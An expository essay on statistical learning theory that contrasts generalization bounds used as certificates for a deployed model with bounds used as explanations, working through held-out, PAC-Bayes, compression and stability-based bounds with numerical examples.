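# Certificates and Explanations: Two Aims of Generalization Theory and What Each Offers AI Alignment

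## What is a generalization bound, and what can it be for?

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which grew out of the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and is still the main mathematical framework for machine learning. People want generalization bounds for two different reasons. Some want a certificate, which is a number that limits the error of a particular trained model that someone intends to use. Others want an explanation of why a training method, applied to certain data, produces models that do well on new data, and of when it would fail to. Both matter to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, because a justified claim that a system will behave well in use might rest on either.

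### The setting

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, takes as an example a conservation project that wants to count the European seabass swimming past an underwater camera. Somebody labels a pile of photographs by hand, seabass or no seabass. These labelled photographs are the training sample S, and m stands for their number. A learning algorithm takes S and returns a model h, which assigns a label to any photograph, old or new. (Much of the literature calls h a hypothesis or a classifier.)

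A loss function scores a single prediction, here as 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical risk of h, written R̂_S(h), is its average loss on the sample S. The population risk, R(h), is its expected loss on a new example from a stated distribution D, which with this loss is the probability of a mistake. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. People care about the population risk, which they can't observe directly, but they can compute the empirical risk.

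To connect the two, the theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution D. In the river, D covers which fish swim past, how the light falls on them and how often the label is wrong. Nobody has to know what D is, but the assumption is still substantial. Ten photographs of one shoal are hardly independent, and a camera moved to another river faces a different distribution. As Sterkenburg notes, statisticians disagree about how often the assumption is realistic, and distribution shift, a difference between the distribution behind the sample and the one in use, undermines the quantity that the bound limits.

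An i.i.d. sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so a bound comes with a confidence level, 1−δ, meaning that it holds with at least that probability over the draw of the sample. A bound can hold and still be vacuous, which means it guarantees no more than what is true of every model, such as "the error is at most 100%".

### A certificate from 10,000 held-out examples

Suppose the project sets aside 10,000 labelled photographs and uses none of them to train or choose the model. The finished model gets 200 of them wrong, an error of 2%. How high could its population risk be?

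Hoeffding's inequality answers this. It limits how far the average of n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from its expected value. For a fixed model h and a fresh sample T of n examples,

P[ R(h) − R̂_T(h) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012. So the model's true error is at most about 3.2%, at 95% confidence. Many textbooks use a two-sided version, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which also limits how far the test error can exceed the true error. It gives 3.4%.

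This calculation doesn't use the number of parameters, the architecture, the training algorithm or the size of the training sample. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) stresses that a held-out bound depends neither on the algorithm nor on the training set behind the model, and that this is why it is so much tighter than the usual alternatives. But this also makes it useless as an explanation. A large neural network and a rough rule of thumb get the same 3.2% if each makes 200 mistakes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) objects that, as an explanation, the held-out bound amounts to the claim that the learner does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. An explanation would have to show how training on one set of photographs produced a model that was right about another.

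### From held-out data to training data

The same inequality is not valid when applied to the training sample, so we can't use it that way to avoid needing extra data. The reason it is invalid there shapes most of the subject.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that stores every training example with its label, outputs the stored label when given that example again, and outputs 0 for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but if half of all instances have the label 1 and exact repeats almost never occur, its population risk is one half. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this predictor because it requires a model chosen independently of the sample, and this one was built from the sample.

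Nagarajan describes the failure in terms of misleading samples. A sample is misleading for a fixed model if the model's empirical risk on that sample is far from its population risk. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the misleading samples for each fixed model have small total probability, but it doesn't identify them. Different models can have different misleading samples, so a learning algorithm that picks its model after looking at S may every time pick one for which S is misleading.

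The classical remedy is to demand a sample that misleads about no model in the class at all. For a class H of models, uniform convergence is the property that

P[ for all h in H: |R(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of S and the margin ε shrinks to zero as m grows. The important change from Hoeffding's inequality is that "for all h" now stands inside the probability. Whatever model the algorithm picks from H, and however it picks, the guarantee covers it. (Sterkenburg, like most textbooks, asks that this hold for every distribution D. Nagarajan works with one distribution at a time, which is a weaker demand.)

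For a finite class the proof takes two lines. Each model has a misleading set of probability at most 2exp(−2mε²), and the chance that S falls into any of these sets is at most the sum of their probabilities, 2|H|exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ)/2m).

The margin widens slowly as a bound covers more models, because it depends on their number only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two-sided margin is 1.4 percentage points for one fixed model and 2.3 points for a thousand models fixed in advance.

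### A parameter count that certifies nothing

Neural networks have rather more than a thousand possible settings. Bounds that charge for the number of parameters p typically take the form

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + O(√(p/m)),

where the O hides a constant. Take a network with a billion parameters and 60,000 training examples. Then √(p/m) is about 129. Since no error rate can exceed 1, a limit of 129 on the gap is vacuous by a wide margin.

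The bound is still vacuous when no constant is hidden. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a rough calculation that includes every constant. A computer that stores each parameter in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64p) different models with p parameters, so the formula for finite classes applies. For the billion-parameter network, it gives a margin of about 608. Bringing that margin below 1 would take more than 22 billion training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats classical parameter counting as often vacuous for modern networks.

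The theorem is still true, and it could have helped explain generalization because it covers every network of the given shape and applies before any has been trained. If the margin had been 0.01, the explanation would have been that, with so much data and so few adjustable numbers, a model of this shape cannot fit the training sample well and then do much worse on new examples. With a margin of 129, the theorem does not support that explanation. A worse problem is that the margin grows with p, whereas in practice, as Nagarajan points out, larger networks often generalize better than smaller ones.

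The number of parameters is a crude measure of what matters for uniform convergence. The standard measure for two-label problems is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of instances on which the models in the class can produce every possible labelling. Uniform convergence over all distributions holds exactly when this dimension is finite. In a well-known example that Sterkenburg repeats, the class of classifiers built from the sine functions x ↦ sin(αx) has a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension.

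### How the two aims differ

The held-out calculation gives a bound on the error without explaining it, while the parameter count has the form of an explanation but gives no useful bound. Other bounds can have the same shortcomings, because certifying a model's error and explaining it require different things of a bound.

Certificates and explanations differ in what they have to cover. A certificate covers a single model, the one someone is about to deploy. An explanation has to cover a training method on a family of tasks, including models that nobody has trained yet, and it should identify tasks on which the method would fail. Even a thousand certificates would not provide an explanation, because any regularity they revealed would still need to be explained.

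Certificates and explanations also differ in timing. *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2017) distinguishes between how well a learner did on data already drawn and how well it will do on data yet to come. An a posteriori bound addresses the first and may depend on the learner, the distribution and the data. An a priori bound addresses the second and can depend at most on the learner and the distribution, since the data do not exist yet. Certificates are a posteriori, while explanations tend to be a priori, though a quantity measured in trained networks can be an important part of an explanation.

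*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) finds that a priori and a posteriori bounds each have the same weakness in learning theory as in numerical analysis, where the two terms are also common. Its a priori estimates depend on properties of the target function, the true relationship that the model is meant to learn, and they are not tight even when those properties are known exactly. A posteriori bounds are easy to evaluate, but those it considers control only the gap between training error and error on new data. A model with 40% error on its training sample is still a bad model, even if its gap is certified to be at most one point.

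A bound meant as a certificate may use any information that leaves the proof valid, and fresh labelled data are especially useful. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can also produce certificates from the training data, though with drawbacks. A bound meant as an explanation faces a stricter standard, at least on the common view that it may use no more information than the learner had. This restriction has mathematical consequences. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, in the overparameterized setting, no bound that depends only on the training set, the learned model and the class of models can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution. A tight bound in this setting therefore also needs information or assumptions about the algorithm or the data distribution.

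Certificates and explanations are judged by different standards. A certificate must be valid and should be tight, since its usefulness depends on whether the bound is 3% or 30%. Nagarajan suggests a gentler test for explanations, because theoretical tools tend to be imprecise about constants and a small stray factor can push a bound past 100%. Under this test, the bound should change as the real gap does, shrinking as the training set grows, widening as the labels get noisier, and not growing with the parameter count. We could still learn something from a vacuous bound that passes. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defends the study of bounds on similar grounds: making them small in realistic situations would take an enormous amount of training data, but their form helps to show why some methods work well and others do not. This seems right, though a formula can track the gap across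 a handful of experiments without identifying anything that causes it.

One piece of work can still serve both aims. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a network's error by adding three measured terms: the error of a simple classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer, how often that classifier disagrees with the network, and how much the network's predictions change when part of the training data is missing. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the sum certifies an error of at most 12.4%. The explanatory claim rests on a separate experiment, whose result does not affect the certificate's validity. When the researchers disrupted the grouping of images by class inside the network, generalization disappeared while accuracy on the training data stayed at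 100%.

### Other ways to draw the line

This discussion has so far used two purposes for a bound, but Nagarajan distinguishes three. A bound may have explanatory, predictive or utilitarian power, and its purpose determines what information it may use and how to evaluate it. Prediction includes both certification and ranking. Someone who only wants to know which of two networks is better can use a bound that is far off in absolute terms. A utilitarian bound inspires a better training algorithm. It may use any information the improved algorithm would have, and the test is whether that algorithm performs better. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, had already made a similar distinction, recommending test-set bounds for reporting results and, sometimes, training-set bounds as a direct motivation for learning algorithms.

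Another distinction, from the 2017 debates about deep networks, is between descriptive and prescriptive theory. A doctor who hears that a patient sleeps badly and replies "sleep disorder" has only described the complaint, while one who examines the patient and finds an obstruction that surgery can remove has found a way to treat it. Critics say much of classical theory is descriptive in this sense. For example, Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. In a two-label problem, a model might get all m training examples right and all m held-out examples wrong. If we flip the held-out labels, the same model fits all 2m examples. Because the split into halves was random, the class can evidently fit randomly altered labels, which is what high Rademacher complexity means. We can therefore infer high complexity from the failure to generalize, without looking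 inside the model.

The charge is a fair criticism of bounds as explanations, but it doesn't affect their use as certificates. When a class has low complexity, the resulting bound is valid even if it offers little insight. The prescriptive standard may also be too strict for explanations, since an account of why networks generalize could be correct without giving engineers anything to change.

Sterkenburg separates two guarantees that both follow from uniform convergence. One is "what you see is what you get": for every model in the class, the empirical risk is within ε of the population risk. The other, reliability, concerns the rule of choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk. Write ĥ for the model this rule picks and h* for the best model in the class. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

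R(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂_S(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The outer steps follow from uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. So the rule probably finds a model nearly as good as the best available.

The best model in the class may be poor. If every model in the class mislabels at least 30% of the photographs, reliability guarantees little. The project can notice this through the other guarantee, "what you see is what you get", because the training error will probably be high as well. That guarantee becomes a certificate once someone fills in the training error. Reliability describes a method in advance, as an explanation must, but it doesn't explain why the class should contain a good model. Since both guarantees come from a single theorem, certifying and explaining seem better thought of as uses of a result than as two separate kinds of theorem.

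### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in the held-out result applies to the procedure before sampling. If we repeatedly drew 10,000 examples and computed the bound, it would be true at least 95 times in 100. Once the sample is drawn and the bound is computed as 3.2%, nothing random remains, and the model's error either is below 3.2% or is not. Sterkenburg warns against reading the result as "there is a 95% probability that this model's error is below 3.2%".

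An artificial example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose every model a team builds has a true error of exactly 4%. Very rarely, a lucky sample of 10,000 will show only 200 mistakes, and the team will compute a bound of 3.2%. Every 3.2% bound this team computes is false, but Hoeffding's inequality still holds because such samples are so rare.

Drawing a conclusion about a particular model from the guarantee therefore takes a further step. Sterkenburg mentions two ways to take it, named after the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. In Fisher's style, one reasons that either the bound is true or something improbable has happened, and dismisses the improbable. In Neyman's style, one acts on such bounds as a policy and accepts that it will go wrong in a small fraction of cases over the long run. Sterkenburg accepts guarantees of this sort as a justification, and most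 of the field does so without comment. A clean test set makes the bound tighter, but the confidence attached to it still describes the procedure rather than the particular model.

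## How is a single trained model certified?

The arithmetic for certifying a trained model is easy. Most of what can go wrong is in the order of the steps, because each procedure requires fixing something before seeing the data. In a held-out test, that is the model. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds let the model depend on every example, but they require choosing a way to weight or describe models in advance. They then add a penalty for how much the training data influenced the choice of model.

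### Counting mistakes on held-out data

The fish-counting project would first freeze its model, including the parameters, the preprocessing of the photographs and the threshold for reporting a seabass. It would then count the model's mistakes, k, on n held-out photographs and work out which error rates are compatible with that count.

Suppose that the model's population risk is p. Each held-out photograph then acts like the toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability p, and the probability of k or fewer mistakes in n tosses is the binomial tail

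Bin(n, k, p) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}.

This probability shrinks as p grows. The project would see 200 mistakes or fewer in 10,000 photographs about one time in four if p were 2.1%, but practically never if p were 4%. The certificate is the largest p at which the tail is at least δ, and finding it is called inverting the tail. With 200 mistakes, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the certificate is about 2.25%, compared with 3.2% from Hoeffding's inequality for the same data.

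Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including quantities that vary a lot, whereas the error count of a model that is rarely wrong varies little. A useful compromise relies on the binary KL divergence (KL for Kullback–Leibler),

kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p equals q and grows as it becomes less plausible that a coin with bias p would produce a proportion q of mistakes. With probability at least 1−δ, either the population risk is no higher than the observed error rate or

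kl(k/n ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

In the example, the largest p that satisfies this is about 2.4%. Replacing the left-hand side with the cruder estimate 2(p − q)² gives Hoeffding's margin. Training-data bounds use the same left-hand side.

The choice of bound matters most for very accurate models. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 photographs, the exact binomial calculation certifies an error of at most about ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%. Many people use a third method, treating the error rate as normally distributed and adding two standard deviations. Langford objects that when the model makes no mistakes, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the method gives an error bound of zero with complete confidence from a finite sample. The exact binomial bound never makes this mistake, and it is also almost as tight as possible. For any model with a large enough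 true error, it fails almost exactly a fraction δ of the time.

Freezing the model is the step people are most tempted to skip. If the team tests ten versions on the same 10,000 photographs and keeps the best, it must apply the finite-class correction by replacing δ with δ/10, which widens the Hoeffding margin from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The correction works only if all ten versions existed before anyone looked at the results. A team that studies the mistakes and then retrains needs new test photographs.

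### PAC-Bayes bounds

A model can't learn from the examples held out to certify it. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on those extra examples would have cut the error from 50% to zero. PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to theorems David McAllester proved in the late 1990s, can certify a model using the same examples it was trained on.

Such a bound applies to a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. Researchers fix one distribution, the prior P, before seeing the sample and choose another, the posterior Q, after training. Q may depend on the sample in any way. For each photograph, a computer draws a model at random from Q and uses that model's answer. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, caution against confusing the two uses of the terms.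 P is only a reference distribution, and Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

The distance between the two distributions is the KL divergence,

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_{h∼Q}[ln(Q(h)/P(h))],

which is zero when Q equals P and large when Q concentrates on models to which P gave little probability. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit (one bit is 0.693 nats). In the form named after Matthias Seeger and John Langford, the theorem is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of m examples, every Q satisfies

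kl(R̂_S(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)] / m.

Here R̂_S(Q) and R(Q) are the empirical and population risks averaged over models drawn from Q. The factor ξ(m) grows slowly enough to have little effect on the bound. It is m + 1 in Langford's proof and 2 + √(2m) in a more recent version.

To get a certificate, we compute the right-hand side and find the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, just as in a held-out test. The main difference from the held-out formula is the KL term, which loosens the bound to account for the sample's influence on Q. Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, we can choose Q by any method, including searching for the one that makes the bound smallest.

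### The first such bounds for heavily overparameterized networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach to obtain what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Langford and Rich Caruana had tried it in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

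The data were 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. One of the networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters. Dziugaite and Roy first trained it in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The trained network mislabelled 1.8% of the test images.

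They then built the two distributions. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the network's random starting parameters, with the same variance λ for each. The starting parameters did not depend on the images, so the prior was legitimate, and it was closer to the trained network than a prior centred on zero would have been. They picked λ after seeing the data, but from a list fixed in advance, and added a small term to the bound to account for this choice. The posterior was also normal, initially centred on the trained parameters, with a separate variance for each. Another 200,000 steps of gradient descent adjusted its centre and variances to minimise an upper estimate of the bound.

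For one parameter with prior mean w₀, posterior mean w and posterior variance s, the contribution to the KL divergence is

½ [ s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s) ].

A parameter that stays at its starting value adds nothing to the KL divergence if it keeps the prior's variance, and 1.8 nats if its standard deviation must be ten times smaller. If every parameter had to be that precise, the total would be around 850,000 nats for 55,000 examples, and the bound would be vacuous. In the experiment the total was 5,144 nats, or about 0.011 per parameter. Most of the parameters could evidently vary almost as freely as under the prior without much harm to the network's performance.

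Networks drawn from the posterior mislabelled 2.8% of the training images. The KL divergence and the smaller terms, divided by the sample size, come to about 0.094. This gives an error bound of 16.1%, the largest p for which kl(0.028 ‖ p) ≤ 0.094. The cruder square-root formula would give about 24%. The random networks mislabelled 3.4% of the test images.

Across six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. Its KL divergence was about 201,000 nats and its bound was vacuous, as it should be for a network that got half of the test images wrong.

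These numbers apply only to the randomized network, which draws new parameters for every prediction, and not to the network the procedure started from, which has 1.8% test error and which most people would prefer to use. Langford had already met this difficulty with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Extending the bound to the original classifier requires assuming that a majority vote among the random classifiers is no worse than a single random one, which may hold in practice but isn't true in general.

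Later work shrank the KL term by learning the prior as well as the posterior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on part of the data and the posterior on all of it, then evaluated the certificate only on the examples not used to train the prior. This is valid because the theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the examples that enter the bound. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the certificate is nearly a held-out test of the prior.

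### Charging for description length

A compression bound also uses the training data, but it covers one definite model. It is easiest to derive from the proof for finite classes, which divided the allowed failure probability δ equally among all the models. The shares don't have to be equal. We can give each model h a share δP(h), where the weights P(h) add up to at most 1 and were fixed before anyone saw the sample. If we apply the held-out inequality to each model with its own share and add up the failure probabilities, then with probability at least 1−δ every model satisfies

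kl(R̂_S(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound. A natural way to choose the weights is to fix a code that turns each model into a string of bits and set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the string's length. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then 0.693 nats per bit. McAllester (2017), in *Some Generalization Theory*, proves a version of the theorem in a few lines and notes that it involves no ensemble, meaning no random draw of models.

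The code has to be self-delimiting, so that a decoder can tell where each description ends. Otherwise the weights would add up to more than 1. If each of the 2^80 strings of exactly 80 bits had a weight of 2^(−80), their weights alone would add up to 1, leaving nothing for strings of any other length. The usual solution is to start each description with its length, which is itself written in a self-delimiting code.

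In general, a cleverer proof cannot remove most of the penalty. Langford constructs learning problems on which the Occam's razor bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², close to the maximum failure probability of δ that it guarantees. Any improvement has to use further information about the problem. For example, if all the models in the class behaved identically, the right penalty would be that of a held-out test, but the Occam's razor bound would still include a penalty for choosing among them.

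### An 80-bit model and 792 examples

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapt models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. One model has eight billion parameters in 32 layers. They leave these parameters unchanged and train only one additional number per layer, rounded to 2 bits. A 16-bit scale factor, shared by all layers, converts the rounded values back into usable numbers. The adaptation therefore takes 32 × 2 + 16 = 80 bits.

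The eight billion parameters add nothing to the description, because they belong to the decoder, which everyone has before the sample arrives. Suppose that the adapted judge mislabels 10% of 792 training examples, the number that Lamb and colleagues have for one of their benchmarks. (The 10% is an assumption chosen for the illustration.) With δ = 0.05, the certificate takes five steps:

1. The number 80 takes 11 bits in a self-delimiting code, so the full description is 91 bits long.
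2. Multiplying by 0.693 turns 91 bits into 63.1 nats.
3. The confidence term, ln((2 + √(2 × 792))/0.05), adds 6.7 nats, for a total of 69.8.
4. Dividing by 792 gives a penalty of 0.088 nats per example.
5. The largest p for which kl(0.10 ‖ p) ≤ 0.088 is about 27%.

So the certified error is about 27% at 95% confidence, and most of the penalty comes from the model's description. The confidence term comes from the PAC-Bayes theorem, with a posterior that puts all its probability on one model. The Occam's razor bound replaces that term with the smaller ln(1/δ), or 3.0 nats, and would give a certified error of about 26%.

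The result depends heavily on the length of that description. If each of the 32 layers had its own 16-bit scale factor, the adaptation would take 576 bits, and the same calculation would certify only that the error is at most about 59%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A real certificate also has to include a few details this example omits, such as the random seed and a record of which configuration the researchers selected. On this benchmark, Lamb and colleagues certified error bounds between 36% and 40% for judges whose test errors were between 14% and 20%.

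Now suppose the team had set aside 158 of the 792 examples, a fifth of them, and the finished judge mislabelled 10% of those. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(2.996/316), or 9.7 percentage points, which certifies an error of at most about 20%. The exact binomial calculation, with 16 mistakes, gives about 15%. The held-out test uses only a fifth of the data, but its penalty is 3.0 nats, compared with 69.8 for the compression bound. With the same code and training error, the compression bound would need about 2,000 examples to reach 20%. The comparison is a little unfair to compression, since the held-out test leaves only 634 examples to train on. Whether a training-data bound can give a lower error bound depends partly on how much the other 158 would have improved the model.

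### Assumptions and the objects covered

| | Held-out test | PAC-Bayes | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment before seeing the sample | The model | The prior | The code and its decoder, including any pretrained model |
| Penalty, in nats | ln(1/δ) | KL(Q ‖ P) plus a confidence term | 0.693 per bit of description, plus a confidence term |
| What the certificate covers | The frozen model | A randomized model that draws new parameters for each prediction | The compressed model, as the decoder rebuilds it |

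All three also need the i.i.d. assumption, which Langford describes as the only one in this framework that nobody can verify. A suspicious outsider could in principle check the commitments by withholding the examples until the developer has handed over the model, the prior or the decoder.

In practice, the decoder is the hardest of these to check. A pretrained language model is trained on much of the public internet, and if its training data included the certification examples, the decoder was not fixed independently of the sample and the proof does not apply. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were part of the original models' training data, which is some reassurance but weaker than knowing that they were not. A held-out test on the same benchmark would have the same problem. Using examples written after the model was finished would solve it for both.

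The last row of the table matters when a team deploys a model. Rounding the parameters changes some of a judge's answers, so a team that certifies the compressed judge and then deploys the unrounded one has no certificate for the model it deployed. The same is true of a team that certifies a randomized network and deploys the original. A held-out test avoids this problem more easily because it applies to whichever version the team ran on the held-out examples. No certificate still holds after the distribution changes. In Lamb and colleagues' setting, a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to the chatbot) or a different mix of user requests requires a new calculation on new labelled examples.

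### A computed bound for a training method

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) shows that we can also compute a number for a training method instead of a model. It uses algorithmic stability, which is how little a method's output changes when one training example is replaced. To see why stability limits the generalization gap, suppose we train one model on a sample S and another on the same sample with one example swapped for a new one, z′. Only the second model was trained on z′. If their losses on z′ are nearly equal whichever example we swap, then on average the method does nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples.

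Classical results establish stability by mathematical analysis, under assumptions that deep networks rarely satisfy. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use formal verification, in which a computer derives limits that provably cover every possible case. Their tool follows the training run step by step and keeps an interval for each parameter instead of a single value. Each interval contains every value the parameter could have reached if someone had replaced up to k training examples with anything at all. The tool then uses these intervals to calculate how much the loss could have changed.

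This gives the sensitivity ε(S) of the method at the sample actually drawn, but the expected gap depends on samples that nobody drew. To bridge the difference, they borrow an idea from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing facts about individuals. They define

B(S) = sup over S* of ε(S*) e^(−β d(S, S*)),

where d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which two samples differ and β > 0 sets how quickly distant samples lose weight. B changes slowly from one sample to the next, so its value at the observed sample is informative about its typical value. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the observed sample of n examples,

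E_S[R(A_S) − R̂_S(A_S)] ≤ B(S_obs) · exp( β √((n/2) ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8 ),

where A_S is the model that the method produces from S. With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 whatever the sample size. The supremum runs over all possible samples, but a few verified training runs are enough to bound it, because intervals that allow for 100 replacements also cover every smaller number.

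Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on an artificial two-dimensional dataset, on image classification and on small classifiers trained on top of language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds with a complete proof. An earlier approach that estimates stability numerically gave smaller values on the artificial data, but these often fell below the true gap, so they were not valid upper bounds. The intervals widen with every layer and training step, so the bounds are looser for deeper networks and longer training. The version that averages over test examples can also require an independent validation sample, so it does not always remove the need for held-out data.

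The left-hand side of the theorem is an average over all the training samples the project might have drawn. A method with an average gap of two percentage points can still produce a model with a gap of ten from an unlucky sample, and the theorem can't be used to tell whether this has happened. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker only sketch a looser bound for the individual model. The averaged bound applies to a training method, as an explanation would, but it gives little insight into why the method is stable. They warn that the bound may improve because the verifier's intervals are narrower, not because the method generalizes better.

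## Is a held-out test already the best certificate?

In the example of the safety judge, a held-out test certified an error of about 20% and a compression bound about 27%. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, argue that held-out tests usually give the better certificate in deep learning too. They criticize training the prior on part of the data, the practice behind many of the tightest PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks. They see it as a complicated way to run a held-out test that usually gives a slightly worse number and leaves the model's generalization unexplained.

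### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior centred on random parameters is usually far from the trained network, which makes the KL term large. Researchers can reduce it by training the prior on examples that they then leave out of the bound. With 60,000 labelled images, they might proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on 30,000 images, S₁, and centre the prior P₁ on its parameters.
2. Starting from this prior, train the posterior Q on all 60,000 images.
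3. Compute the bound on the other 30,000 images, S₂, which had no influence on the prior.

Let m₂ be the number of examples in S₂ and R̂₂(Q) the posterior's empirical risk on them. The inequality, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives it, becomes

kl(R̂₂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P₁) + ln(2√m₂/δ)] / m₂.

The split makes the KL term smaller, at the price of dividing by m₂ instead of the full sample size.

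Sometimes this trade is unavoidable. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, construct a problem with 100 training examples in which the earliest ones, noise included, have the most influence on the final parameters. Nobody could predict that noise in advance, so even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution gives a vacuous bound. A prior that may depend on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%. On MNIST, their data-dependent priors gave a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for the best bound published before. (Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% was for a version of the task with only two classes.)

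### Thirteen cases out of fourteen

After the first step, the team already has a trained network and 30,000 images that played no part in training it. It could stop there and run a held-out test. Picard-Weibel and colleagues worked out what that test would have certified in fourteen cases from two earlier papers on PAC-Bayes certificates. For each case they took the error of the network at the centre of the prior and computed the held-out bound for a sample as large as the one behind the PAC-Bayes certificate. The held-out bound was lower in thirteen of the fourteen. These are six of the cases, all at 96.5% confidence:

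| Dataset | Examples in the bound | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound | Error of the prior's central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, half the data for the prior | 30,000 | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
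| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data for the prior | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The held-out bound used the KL form, and the exact binomial form would have been slightly tighter still. The held-out bound also applies to an ordinary network, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate applies to a randomized one.

PAC-Bayes starts at a small disadvantage. Even if the posterior never moves from the prior, the confidence term for 30,000 examples and δ = 0.035 is 9.2 nats, compared with 3.4 for a held-out test. The second stage of training therefore has to reduce the error enough to offset both this difference and the KL divergence it adds. It did on Electricity, where a certificate of 22.3% is possible only if the posterior's empirical error was about 21% or less. It usually doesn't, because networks drawn from a wide prior make more mistakes, so researchers choose a narrow one, and then any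 movement of the parameters increases the KL divergence sharply.

Some researchers who work on PAC-Bayes bounds agree. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave data-dependent priors out of their experiments. They concede that on CIFAR-10 using them is equivalent to a train–test split with extra complexity, since the posteriors barely differ from the priors and perform no better. Without these priors, but with tighter formulas and a better training objective, their best certificates bounded the error rate at 31.5% on MNIST and about 74% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. In November 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still described the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from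 a train–test split.

### What a good guarantee requires of the prior

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how empirical risk is distributed among models drawn from the prior. The architecture and the process that generated the data matter only through their effect on this distribution. The class includes the KL bound above but excludes some bounds that use the variance of the losses.

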